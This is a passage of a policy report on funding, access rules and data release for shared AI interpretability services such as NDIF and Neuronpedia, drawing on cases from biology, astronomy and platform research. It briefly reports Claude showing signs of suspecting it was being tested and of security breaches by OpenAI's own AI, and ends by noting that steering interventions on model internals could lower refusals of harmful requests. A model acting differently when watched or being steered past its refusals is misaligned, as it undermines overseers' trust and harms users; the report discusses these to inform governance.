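NSF stopped funding TAIR despite its popularity. It had been paying $1.6 million a year and decided in 2009 to reduce this to nothing over four years, according to the journalist Bob Grant's *Plant Data, for a Price*. Users wrote to NSF in protest, but the programme officers did not read the letters until after the decision because NSF policy barred them from considering such letters, according to Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Historical Record of Discussion on Transition to Subscriptions*. TAIR found a few sponsors, including the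 agricultural companies Dow AgroSciences and Syngenta, but its public funding ended in August 2013.

The remaining staff founded a non-profit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, to run TAIR on subscriptions. Companies, universities and individuals have had to pay for full access since 1 April 2014, according to Phoenix Bioinformatics' *TAIR Funding*, and people whose institutions don't subscribe can pay as they go. TAIR releases its data free of charge after a year, so subscribers mainly pay for new data and full use of the website.

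TAIR was covering its own costs within a year of the change. Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Celebrating 25 years of The Arabidopsis Information Resource* (2024) reports that the staff still add data every week, have rebuilt the website, and are leading a project to redescribe the plant's genes.

The effect on use is harder to judge. Subscription income reflects how many institutions found TAIR worth the price, but not how many students or researchers elsewhere gave up after reaching the limit on free pages. An operator writing its own anniversary article is unlikely to dwell on them. TAIR's survival is good evidence that users can fund a database, but much weaker evidence that charging them does little harm.

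FlyBase, a fruit fly genetics database started in 1992, lost its funding much faster. Its main grant from the US National Institutes of Health, roughly $2 million a year, went to Harvard, which shared it with teams at other universities. In May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of Harvard's federal grants in a dispute unrelated to FlyBase. FlyBase asked fly laboratories around the world for donations, and Harvard told its FlyBase staff that they would lose their jobs. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the cancellations were unlawful, but by then FlyBase had spent months looking for emergency money.

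TAIR had four years' warning that its funding would end, while FlyBase had almost none. NDIF's position resembles FlyBase's because a single federal award to Northeastern University pays for most of its staff. A second institution with its own funding and a working copy of the service would reduce the risk of a sudden shutdown more than a larger grant to Northeastern would.

Interpretability would have difficulty copying TAIR's subscriptions because the field is so small. TAIR's old grant came to about $27 a year for each scientist who used it. NDIF's $2.25 million comes to $1,875 for each of the roughly 1,200 members of its online chat, many of whom probably never run an experiment on the shared servers. A well-funded laboratory might pay that, since renting one H100 for a month at $3 an hour costs about $2,200. Most students and newcomers couldn't, and they have the fewest alternatives.

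TAIR's one-year delay would also do more damage in this field. A plant's genome changes little in a year, but Moonshot followed Kimi K2 Thinking with Kimi K2.5 in less than three months.

### Whether somebody else could take over

In 2015 Geoffrey Bilder, Jennifer Lin and Cameron Neylon published the Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure, a set of rules for organisations that researchers depend on. Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for academic papers, later adopted them. Under the rules on money, an organisation should use temporary grants only for temporary projects and pay for daily operations from lasting income. It should keep a reserve, typically enough for 12 months, to wind down in an orderly way. Any fees should be for services, not data.

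Another group of rules is meant to let users copy the whole infrastructure and run it elsewhere if the operator fails or stops serving them. These rules require open-source software, openly licensed data, a practical way to download that data, and a promise not to use patents against a successor. The principles also ask for a "living will", a plan for closing the organisation or handing over its work.

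Neuronpedia does well on the insurance rules. Its code and data are under the permissive MIT licence, and Lin describes how anyone can run a private copy, import the public data and replace individual parts, such as the server that runs the models. Storing all five terabytes would cost a successor about $1,200 a year. The main weakness, which Lin named when releasing the code in 2025, was that outsiders might find it too poorly documented or organised to use. Another problem is that papers cite features by their addresses on neuronpedia.org, so many of these links would break if a successor had the data but not the domain.

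NDIF's users could take over the software too. The university in Ansbach has already run it on its own GPUs, and the open-weight models are available from Hugging Face. But a successor would need its own GPUs, since the users could not take over those at NCSA. Renting one eight-GPU server would cost around $210,000 a year at the price above. The successor would also need people who know how to keep a large shared model running.

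Neither service meets the funding rules, because both pay for daily operations largely with temporary grants. A 12-month reserve for Neuronpedia would have been about $250,000 at its 2024 minimum, which one foundation could provide in a single payment. Funding that reserve looks like a better use of the money than paying for another batch of labels.

### Six ways to pay

The table compares the main funding sources on continuity, independence and free access. It lists voluntary company donations separately from a compulsory levy because they differ in continuity and independence.

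| Source | How long does it last? | Who could put pressure on the operator? | Free for researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term grant | Until the end date | The funder, mostly at renewal | Yes |
| Core public funding | Often decades, but a government can cut it | The government | Yes |
| Subscription | While enough users pay | Large subscribers, though no single one has much power | Only partly |
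| Company donation | Until the company changes its plans | The companies whose models and methods the service covers | Yes |
| Company levy | As long as the law or contract behind it | Companies have less power if an independent body distributes the money | Yes |
| Commercial provider | While it makes money or finds investors | Owners and major customers | Usually not |

The commercial option has become harder to rely on. Goodfire, which harvested Kimi's activations, raised money to develop an interpretability platform called Ember. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, and that Sam Altman had spoken with the company several times as OpenAI tried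 to understand security breaches by its own AI. If such a deal went through, a researcher studying OpenAI's models on Goodfire's platform would be relying on a tool that OpenAI owned. The public services cost little by comparison. NDIF's entire $9 million award is less than 0.2% of $5 billion.

A levy would bring in companies' money without letting each company choose what to support. Museums and seed banks face a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sustaining Scientific Collections in the Age of AI* proposes that they license their data to developers of for-profit models while keeping it free for non-commercial science. US research facilities already work on this principle. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) charges companies $1,200 for a standard sample of peanut butter that they use to check their measurements.

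Neuronpedia can't simply adopt that scheme, because the MIT licence already lets any company use its published data for free, and Neuronpedia can't withdraw that permission from copies people have downloaded. It could still charge companies for heavy use of its GPUs or for adding their latest methods quickly, which would fit the rule about charging for services. Academic access could stay free. A compulsory levy would need a law or an agreement among developers, so it is a poor plan for the next two years.

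For a small field, core public funding and more than one host look like the best base. Company payments could then cover extra capacity that the service could do without. Government money carries political risk, as the FlyBase case shows, so foundations could add most by paying for the reserve and a second copy abroad.

### What the US government has funded

In March 2025, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, asked the US government for three things:

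- sustained funding for interpretability research, including NDIF
- a working group on interpretability and control standards at NIST
- dedicated computing for interpretability from NSF and the Departments of Energy and Defense

They argued that closed American models were pushing researchers towards Chinese ones. Studies of how models reason had concentrated on DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI did not let outsiders inspect its own reasoning models. They also described Meta as the only US company releasing large models openly, which is no longer true since the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Amazon Ergo. They have a stake in the proposal. David Bau directs NDIF, Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, and Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that audits AI systems under contract. They know the field well, but their case for funding it is best read as an application for funding.

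The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the government make interpretability a strategic priority in its research plan, sign research agreements with companies and interpretability groups, and prefer interpretable systems when buying AI. It suggests funding methods including grants, prizes and tax credits, which mostly reward new work. It also suggests that federal agencies could be early customers for interpretability platforms. This idea is the most relevant to upkeep, because customers can keep paying after a platform is finished.

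The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended some of this. It called for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA, and for making these subjects a priority in the national research plan. It did not commit to paying for NDIF's operation.

Since then NSF has put substantial sums into general research infrastructure. In September 2025, NSF invited bids to run an operations centre for NAIRR, which had started as a pilot, in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A year later, Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* reported a $35 million award and a monthly cycle of applications for computing time. In July 2026 NSF announced $83 million for data services, partly to turn one pilot into a national service. Another NSF programme offers $100 million for state and regional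 AI infrastructure hubs.

Together these come to $218 million, and about 1% of that would run NDIF for a year at its present rate. But the money is for science in general, so interpretability services have to compete with everything else. NAIRR is probably the most useful of these programmes for them now. Non-profits can apply, and it requires open results, which suits both NDIF and Neuronpedia. However, it provides computing time, which doesn't cover engineers' salaries. NSF has accepted that general AI infrastructure needs an operating budget, so NDIF could defend a request for one more easily than in 2024.

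### Company tools and coding agents

AI companies already build many of the tools, so public funders might reasonably leave the job to them. Google DeepMind paid for Gemma Scope 2, which involved 110 petabytes of data and was far beyond any university's budget. Anthropic released its circuit-tracing software, and Alibaba released Qwen Scope. Public funders would waste money trying to match these projects.

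Others still do much of the upkeep on what companies release. Neuronpedia hosts the website for Anthropic's circuit-tracing tool. Companies also change direction, as Google DeepMind's team did when it stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The files the team released remain useful after such a decision if somebody keeps them online and working with current software. Company releases therefore give public funders a good reason to spend less on building and more on upkeep.

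Coding agents are a stronger reason to question the budgets. If an agent can rebuild Neuronpedia in a few days, paying people to maintain the old version makes little sense. In March 2025, Lin reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had built a new steering app from Neuronpedia's components after a single prompt, with no manual corrections. Agents have improved a lot since then. They can probably do much of the work that filled Lin's 70-hour weeks, and labour was the largest cost in the $250,000 request. A funder reading a similar budget today should ask why the project needs the same number of programmers.

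When code is easier to write, there is more of it to maintain. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists eight updates from January to November 2026, compared with five from the end of March to November 2025. The additions included natural language autoencoders, the Jacobian lens and its replacement, and a viewer for attention heads. Somebody had to choose which methods to add, check that they worked and keep them running. Agents can help with the checking, but they also make it easy for users to submit thousands of experiments, which raises the GPU bill.

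Rebuilding a feature database also leaves researchers without a common reference. If five groups each ask an AI agent to build a new one, they may get five good websites with different labels and addresses, and a citation to one won't work on the others. A funder could reasonably cut the programming budget but keep paying for GPUs, the web address, the stored data and at least one person to respond when something breaks.

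## Deciding who may use a shared facility

Even when grants make a shared facility free to use, its GPU capacity is limited. Somebody has to choose which models to load, who gets an account, how much each person may use and when to revoke access. At a small service, the engineers who keep the servers running probably make most of these choices. If they decide not to load a model because GPU memory is short, that can stop a project just as rejecting its application would.

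### Models and accounts

NDIF keeps two Llama models loaded and deploys others on demand, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developer saved partway through training. The team doesn't explain in its FAQ how it chooses which models to keep loaded. NDIF has an eleven-person external board that advises on strategy and community needs, and the board could discuss a rule for making that choice.

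Loading whichever models get the most requests undercounts demand for models the facility doesn't offer, because those models don't show up in its request logs. Participants in the eDIF pilot, for example, asked for small Qwen and Gemma 3 models, which the server didn't have. Heithoff and colleagues also plan to give particular attention to smaller European models that are hard to get elsewhere, such as Salamander from Barcelona and Teuken from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes.

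Anyone can install NNsight, but NDIF says the NSF-funded computing on its shared servers is for people in research and education who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A researcher in Nairobi with neither can therefore use the software but apparently not the shared GPUs. Eligible users create an account through CILogin, which lets them identify themselves with their university login.

eDIF had a similar rule for Europe, and it also judged applicants. It advertised by email and on Discord, a chat platform, and chose 16 of 29 people. Heithoff and colleagues list a European affiliation, a focus on interpretability, motivation, expertise and a need for heavy computation. Whether the experiment would run on the available GPUs was decisive. These are sensible criteria for a six-week test of unfinished software. A permanent service that insisted on proven expertise would mostly serve people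 who had already found another way into the field.

### Limits and queues

Neuronpedia is open to everyone but limits how much each person can use. It allows 120 NLA requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, for a total of 1,920 tokens. Describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation uses about half of that allowance, so a study of 1,000 such conversations would take about three weeks of continuous use. Lin and Chanin say the limit is meant to give everyone access, and they invite researchers who need more to email them. This works while only a few people ask, but if hundreds did, extra access could depend on who writes a persuasive email or already knows the team.

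A flat limit also doesn't account for some models needing much more computing power than others. The National Research Platform, a shared computing service for researchers, sets a different limit for each model on its *Fair Use* page. One person may have two requests running at once on Kimi, four on GLM-4.7 and 16 on gpt-oss. Anyone who needs more has to arrange it with the administrators in advance. When the page appeared, the software did not yet enforce these limits, and users were supposed to report slow service in a chat channel.

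The order in which a server handles requests matters as much as the limits. eDIF handled them in order of arrival. Under that rule, if one person submits 700 patching runs on a 70B model, the next person waits almost half an hour. A server that takes one request from each user in turn would start the next person's run within seconds and delay the large batch by only the length of that run. This doesn't require anyone to judge the merit of the research, but it does require a cap on the length of a single job and a check that nobody uses multiple accounts.

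Heithoff and colleagues are considering two remedies. Quotas seem better than reserved time slots for exploratory work, because an exclusive slot would again leave GPUs idle, which sharing was supposed to prevent.

### Hiding applicants' names at the Hubble Space Telescope

A facility can't use a queue to decide whether one group should get several hundred GPU-hours to collect a model's activations. Astronomers face similar choices. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs Hubble's science programme, receives more than 1,000 proposals a year and accepts about a fifth, according to Strolger and Natarajan's *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*. Panels of astronomers read and rank the proposals.

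For years the panels knew who was applying. Strolger and Natarajan report that from 2001 to 2012, proposals led by women succeeded 19% of the time on average, compared with about 23% for those led by men. The gap didn't depend on how many women sat on the panels, and it was smaller among applicants who had finished their doctorates since 2000. STScI first tried making the names less prominent, but the gap persisted.

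In 2018 the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) removed applicants' names from proposals to use the Hubble Space Telescope. Applicants had to describe their projects without revealing who they were. The panels ranked the proposals first, then looked at each team's credentials to check that it could do the work. STScI's *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* describes this as probably the first fully anonymous process in a large proposal review in the physical sciences.

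In the blog post *Discount men*, Dicks gives the success rates after the change as 8.7% for women and 8.0% for men. These numbers are weak evidence that hiding names works, though many people have repeated them as proof. Only about 40 of roughly 490 proposals won time in that round, so one fewer award to a woman would have erased the difference. The round was also unusual, with success rates far below the usual fifth, because STScI had planned it around the Webb telescope's first call for proposals and then postponed that call.

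Reviewers' ratings are more informative. *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (Johnson and Kirk, 2020) examined applications from before and after reviewers stopped seeing applicants' names. Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the paper puts the data at 15,545 applicants over 16 rounds. Male reviewers rated women significantly worse than men when they could see the names, and this difference disappeared when they couldn't. Rounds weren't assigned to the two systems at random, so changing attitudes may explain part of the result. But the change occurred among male reviewers, the group that had shown the bias, which makes hiding the names the likelier cause.

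*Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* (Berkowitz, 2021) reports that NASA and other agencies were adopting dual-anonymous review by the end of 2021, and that the ALMA radio observatory in Chile had used it. STScI suspects that reviewers also favour seniority and famous institutions, which are harder to measure than gender. Those are probably the biases to worry about in interpretability, where a few laboratories have most of the reputation. Hiding names would work less well in such a small field, because a reviewer can often guess the group from its research methods. But it takes little effort, and a facility could easily copy STScI's practice of judging the experiment before checking the people.

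STScI knew it had a problem only because it had recorded who applied and who won. An interpretability service could keep the same records from the first application it receives.

### GISAID and the power to suspend

GISAID began in 2008 as a database of influenza genomes. Many laboratories, especially in poorer countries, were reluctant to put sequences in open archives, where better-equipped groups could publish on them first. GISAID offered them some protection. Its users identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them and agree not to pass the data on.

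This attracted many depositors, and by early 2021 the database held over 700,000 coronavirus genomes from more than 160 countries, according to Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration*. But a dozen scientists complained to the journal about an opaque admission process, unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters. One of them, Hinrichs, asked for a direct data feed and instead lost access to two bulk files. Science reports that she then had to download sequences 10,000 at a time, without most of the accompanying information. At that rate, 700,000 genomes take 70 downloads. She emailed GISAID repeatedly but did not get the files back.

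A more public dispute followed in March 2023. Scientists at China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention had uploaded sequences from the Wuhan market linked to early Covid cases, and an international group found them and published a report on them. The next day, GISAID (2023) emailed the group that it had suspended their accounts while it investigated complaints about how they had used the data. The Hindu reports that by the afternoon of 22 March a member of the group had announced that they had regained access after supplying proof that they had tried to collaborate with the Chinese team.

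GISAID's spokesperson told Science Chronicle (2025) that GISAID had warned the authors that publishing would break the access agreement, and that they published anyway. The authors have evidence that they sought collaboration, which suggests that the two sides read the agreement differently. GISAID could fairly enforce its rules, since depositors had relied on them. But it decided on the penalty before it finished investigating, and by then suspension could not stop the publication. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, called such conduct "secretive and punitive" (South China Morning Post, 2023).

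In a public statement, GISAID defends its approach as a matter of fairness to contributors whom others too often marginalise, but concedes that its governance did not keep up with its growth during the pandemic. GISAID's *Data-related complaints, 28 September 2025* (2025) accuses a small group of users of misusing data they had received for public dashboards. Its *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) presents the dispute as one about special permissions and insists that GISAID treats all users equally.

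GISAID (2026) also published a letter to one of these users, with the name removed. The letter explains that GISAID investigated a report that data had reached people without accounts, and traced the route using records with unique features in this user's feed. This reason is specific enough for the user to dispute. Immediate suspension is also easier to defend in such a case, because nobody can take back leaked data. The remaining weakness is that GISAID writes the agreement, investigates breaches and decides on the penalty.

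Francois Balloux, a geneticist at University College London, suggested another motive for the 2023 suspensions: GISAID had worked hard to win the Chinese agency's trust and didn't want to lose it as a depositor. If he is right, any facility that depends on a few suppliers should expect the same pressure. A service that hosts a company's unreleased model, for instance, would have to decide what to do when the company objects to a user's findings.

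### Research by a company's permission

Facebook has supplied the data for research about itself. In 2018 the political scientists Gary King and Nate Persily founded Social Science One to arrange access to the company's data for academics. It gave approved researchers a large dataset about links that people had shared. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the dataset with a report that Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content, and the numbers didn't match. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it couldn't detect.

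This was a damaging omission in data meant for studying politics and misinformation. Facebook apologised and called it an error. Only Facebook had the complete records, so the researchers could not have found the omission from the dataset alone. Giglietto needed a second source to notice it.

The company's next project gave outsiders more influence. Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, whom King and Persily had recommended, led a team of 17 academics who worked with Facebook's parent company, Meta, on studies of the 2020 US election. Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* calls the team's access "no-strings-attached". *The 2020 election on Facebook*, from CITAP, the research centre of one of the academics, describes it more precisely, saying that the team had limited access to data and that Meta employees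 ran the analyses on the raw user data.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stresses that the academics had full independence and received no pay from the company. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who followed the whole project as an outside observer, judged the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy in a 2023 Science article, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. But he argued that nobody should use the project as a model, because it produced "independence by permission". He wrote that Meta had "set the agenda", in a passage quoted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Such an arrangement can produce good research, but the company decides whether there will be more.

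The arrangement was also slow. Ingram notes that the team planned to publish in summer 2021 but postponed several times, partly because the analysis took longer than expected. The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Meta's Nick Clegg then presented them as further evidence that the platforms' main features alone do little harm to politics. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that some of the academics disagreed.

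### The European Union's vetted researchers

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a public authority decides which researchers get access to platform data. Article 40 lets researchers studying risks to society request non-public data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Since October 2025, they have been able to apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, which the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* describes as an independent authority in each member state. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the request to the company. The company can ask for changes if it lacks the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides whether to accept the changes.

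The European Commission's public criteria for applicants, listed in its *FAQs* (2025), include independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, the ability to keep data secure, and a request no larger than the research needs. Applicants for non-public data must also publish their results free of charge and belong to a research organisation. The last requirement excludes independent researchers, and NDIF's affiliation rule may exclude them too.

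The law also addresses part of Wagner's complaint about the agenda. Outsiders can't ask for data that they don't know exists, so companies have to publish catalogues of what they hold. The European Commission says the catalogues need not be exhaustive and researchers may request unlisted data. An interpretability facility could publish a similar catalogue of a closed model's layers, saved checkpoints and feature dictionaries.

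So far the procedure has been slow. Coordinators have 80 working days, about four months, to decide on an application, and *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* gave February 2026 as the expected date of the first decisions. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May, but no researcher had obtained access. On 19 May, the Commission and several coordinators met the companies to help move the first requests forward (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

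One likely bottleneck is that a single national authority, Ireland's coordinator Coimisiún na Meán, is responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). A new procedure may speed up once officials and companies have handled a few cases. But developers replace their models so quickly that even an on-time decision could come after a model is no longer at the frontier.

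### How much procedure a request deserves

Publishing the criteria takes almost no time and can save some, because people who don't qualify needn't apply. Explaining a refusal takes a few minutes and gives the applicant something to correct. Appeals and neutral deciders are slower, so they are worth having mainly where a wrong decision does real damage.

Reviewing a request can cost more than granting it. If three people each spend half an hour on a proposal and their time costs $100 an hour, the review costs $150. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would buy 50 GPU-hours, or a little over six hours on an eight-GPU server. Reviewing the scientific merits of a smaller request wastes money unless the server is already full. A 476-GPU-hour harvest like the one Goodfire ran on Kimi is clearly worth reviewing.

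The US government's NAIRR programme already separates requests by size. According to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025), a start-up request needs only a short description and gets a capped amount of computing within two weeks. A full request needs a three-page proposal.

| Procedure | Who decides | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's hourly limit | Software | None |
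| NAIRR start-up request | Programme staff | Up to two weeks |
| Hubble proposal | Panels of astronomers | Usually a few months |
| Request under the Digital Services Act | National authority | 80 working days on paper; no access in the first seven months |

An interpretability service could let anyone who meets its published criteria start immediately with a small automatic allowance, and offer a two-week review for larger jobs. Full peer review makes sense only for projects that would occupy much of the server for days. The automatic allowance should be open to people without a university post, if the funder permits it, because a newcomer's short runs use very little computing time.

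Suspensions need a faster procedure than admissions, since they interrupt work that people have already planned. Under the terms of NCSA, the centre that houses NDIF's GPUs, either NCSA, the funder or the project's leader may suspend or end a user's access, and the user must comply immediately. Those terms cover people with NCSA accounts and may not apply to someone who has only an NDIF key.

If a user overloads the server, lowering their limit solves the problem without locking them out. Immediate suspension is reasonable when a user seems to be reading other people's data or breaking into the system, provided the service gives its reasons the same day and someone else hears the appeal within about a week. At NDIF, three members of the external board could hear appeals. One of the board's eleven members works at NCSA and should sit out any case that NCSA started.

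## Releasing or withholding tools and data

A shared facility can only offer the models and data it has. NDIF can't offer Claude, however fair its admission rules are, because Anthropic keeps the weights private. But a developer can release the software for studying a model, or the results of studying it, without releasing the model itself. Each of the three has different uses and risks.

### What an outsider can do with each item

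| Item released | Use to someone who can't run the model |
|---|---|
| Code for a method | They can apply the method to other models |
| Example graphs | They can study the prompts that the developer chose |
| Labels and dashboards | They can read which concepts the developer found, with example texts |
| Dictionary weights | They can measure how similar the features' directions are, and little else |
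| Raw activations | They can train probes and dictionaries, but can't intervene in a run |
| Model weights | With enough GPUs they can now run the model, and so make their own graphs, dictionaries and activations |

A dictionary is of little use without its model because its encoder needs that model's activations as input. Suppose Anthropic published the catalogue of 30 million features that its researchers used for the Dallas experiment. An outsider could count the features and look for pairs with similar directions, but couldn't find out which features are active on the Dallas prompt or switch off the ones for Texas. Activations from Llama wouldn't help, because each model develops its own internal coordinates during training. The 500th number in a Llama vector has no particular connection to the 500th number in a Claude vector.

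People outside the company could read the labels without the model, but they couldn't check them by typing in their own text, as they can on Neuronpedia. They would have to trust the labels, and Chen's work on fuzzing scores gives reasons to doubt them.

Raw activations would solve part of this problem, but they take up a lot of space. The activations Goodfire collected from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking fill 33 terabytes, while all the model's weights would fill about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. For an open-weight model, sharing the weights and letting people compute the activations they need therefore makes more sense. The developer of a closed model could publish a much smaller set of activations from public texts, which would be enough to test some labels and train simple probes.

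### What the companies have published

Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope 2 and Alibaba built Qwen Scope for their own open-weight models, so anyone can make full use of these dictionaries. If a developer releases only the weights, outsiders can train the dictionaries themselves. Neuronpedia lists one that Goodfire trained for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a set that the researcher Andy Arditi trained for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Outsiders can't do this for Claude or Gemini because the weights aren't public, and Neuronpedia lists no dictionary for either.

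Anthropic has mostly released methods and applied them to other companies' models. In June 2025, Lin reported that Neuronpedia displayed attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic's paper. Visitors could generate graphs of their own prompts only for Google's Gemma 2 2B, and they had made almost 5,000.

Anthropic did the same with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the pairs of models that translate activations into text and back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on three Claude models, but the trained NLAs they released are for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They also released the training code, and their paper includes the prompt that produced the warm-up summaries. The model page for one of the Qwen NLAs, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, lists the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and the two public datasets behind its training data. People can also train their own NLAs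 and submit them to Neuronpedia.

Anthropic has an obvious reason to leave Claude out, since both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. For Llama 3.3 70B, kitft's *NLA Models* lists a verbaliser with 71 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 47 billion. An equivalent release for Claude would make public a retrained copy of the whole model and a second copy of roughly its first two-thirds. Somebody could probably train the verbaliser to hold ordinary conversations again. An SAE, the older tool, is harder to read but contains none of the model's own weights, so Anthropic could publish one for Claude at much less risk.

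Withholding the Claude NLAs means that outsiders can't check what Anthropic learns from them. For example, Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Other researchers can look for the same pattern in Llama, which would test the method but not the figures for Claude. It would also be an imperfect test of the method, because the public NLAs were trained on a different mix of data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave activations from chats half the weight in the joint training of the public NLAs, but did not boost chats this way for the Claude ones.

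Publishing a tool doesn't ensure that people check its output, either. At one point Hugging Face counted 646 recent downloads of the Llama verbaliser and only 27 of the reconstructor. The counts for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model were 361 and 30. Download counts are rough because automated programs inflate them, but most users apparently read the verbaliser's descriptions without using the reconstructor to calculate how well they reproduce the activation.

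### Genes that one company controlled

Biologists faced similar choices earlier about when to release data, and economists have measured some of the consequences. In 1996 the heads of the largest laboratories in the publicly funded Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to post new DNA sequences on an open website within 24 hours. US policy had previously allowed six months. A laboratory that broke these "Bermuda rules" could expect grant reviewers to count the violation against its next application.

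Celera, a private company, sequenced the genome at the same time and published a draft in 2001. Academics could use its data free for non-commercial research but couldn't redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500–15,000 for each laboratory. The restrictions on a gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of Celera's genes.

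Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the 1,682 genes, out of 27,882, that Celera controlled for up to two years. By 2009, these genes averaged 1.2 publications each linking them to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. The gap was partly due to the public project targeting medically important genes first. After adjusting for how much scientists had already published on each gene, Williams estimated that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

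A comparison among Celera's own genes is more convincing. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications didn't predict which genes were resequenced later. Researchers were soon publishing at about the same rate on both groups, but they remained less likely to have found even a tentative link to a trait for the genes released in 2003. The data fit a simple model in which an extra year of restrictions means losing a year of research that is never made up.

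Williams measured the effect of Celera's terms, so the results don't show whether 24 hours is better than six months. They also don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company announced its plans, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition.

Gene patents had much less effect. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them, which would have biased a simple comparison. After accounting for this bias in two ways, Sampat and Williams found that patents made no important difference to later research or investment on average.

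The contrast is most likely because a patent restricts what people may do with information they can already see, while Celera controlled the information itself. A closed model's activations are more like Celera's data, but harder to get, since academics could look at Celera's genes without paying.

### Easier access to mice and cell cultures

DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice, Cre-lox and Onco. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers had to buy costly licences and report their progress to the company every year. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) signed agreements with DuPont that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

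Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used the agreements as a natural experiment. They took 2,171 kinds of mouse, found the paper that first described each one, and counted how often later papers cited it. The agreements covered 130 of these kinds. The other 2,041 were made by other methods or arose from natural mutations, and access to them hadn't changed.

In a 2009 draft of the study, Murray and colleagues estimated that the agreements raised citations to the affected mice by 30%. The increase was 22% in the first three years after a short adjustment period and 43% after that. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited that mouse before rose by 38%, while citations by those who had rose by 13%, too little to rule out chance. Papers citing the mice also covered more new topics. Cre-lox mice, which DuPont had restricted more tightly, gained more than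 Onco mice, though the study included only 28 Cre-lox mice. The published version confirms that the agreements drew in new researchers and new lines of research, and adds that scientists didn't create fewer new mice of these kinds.

The finding about newcomers is the most relevant part of this result. A laboratory with an established project will often pay for access or find a way around the restriction. Someone with an unusual idea that probably won't work is less likely to do either, and nobody notices that the experiment was never run.

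*Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010) examined how citations to papers changed when the biological materials they described moved to the American Type Culture Collection, the world's largest library of cells and microbes. The library took in materials from several smaller collections for reasons unrelated to demand for them. The study compared 108 papers that had first described such materials with 108 similar papers whose materials hadn't moved. The transfer raised citations by 57–135%, depending on the statistical model. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports a gain of 70% for papers in leading journals and 116% for papers in lesser-known ones.

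Access was probably only part of the reason. The collection also tests what it receives, which matters because biologists found in the 1970s that a vigorous cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of other widely used lines. Such checks matter most when readers have little other reason to trust a result, which would explain the larger gain for lesser-known journals. The equivalent for a feature dictionary is a database that tests the file and its labels before hosting them, as the Protein Data Bank does with structures. A developer that posts a file on its own website and does nothing more with it probably won't see gains this large.

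### Reasons to withhold

One reason to withhold tools and data is the risk of misuse. An intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals made the model seem to stop treating a scenario as a test. The same kind of intervention, aimed at a different concept, might make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A public dictionary of concept directions could save an attacker the work of finding the right one.

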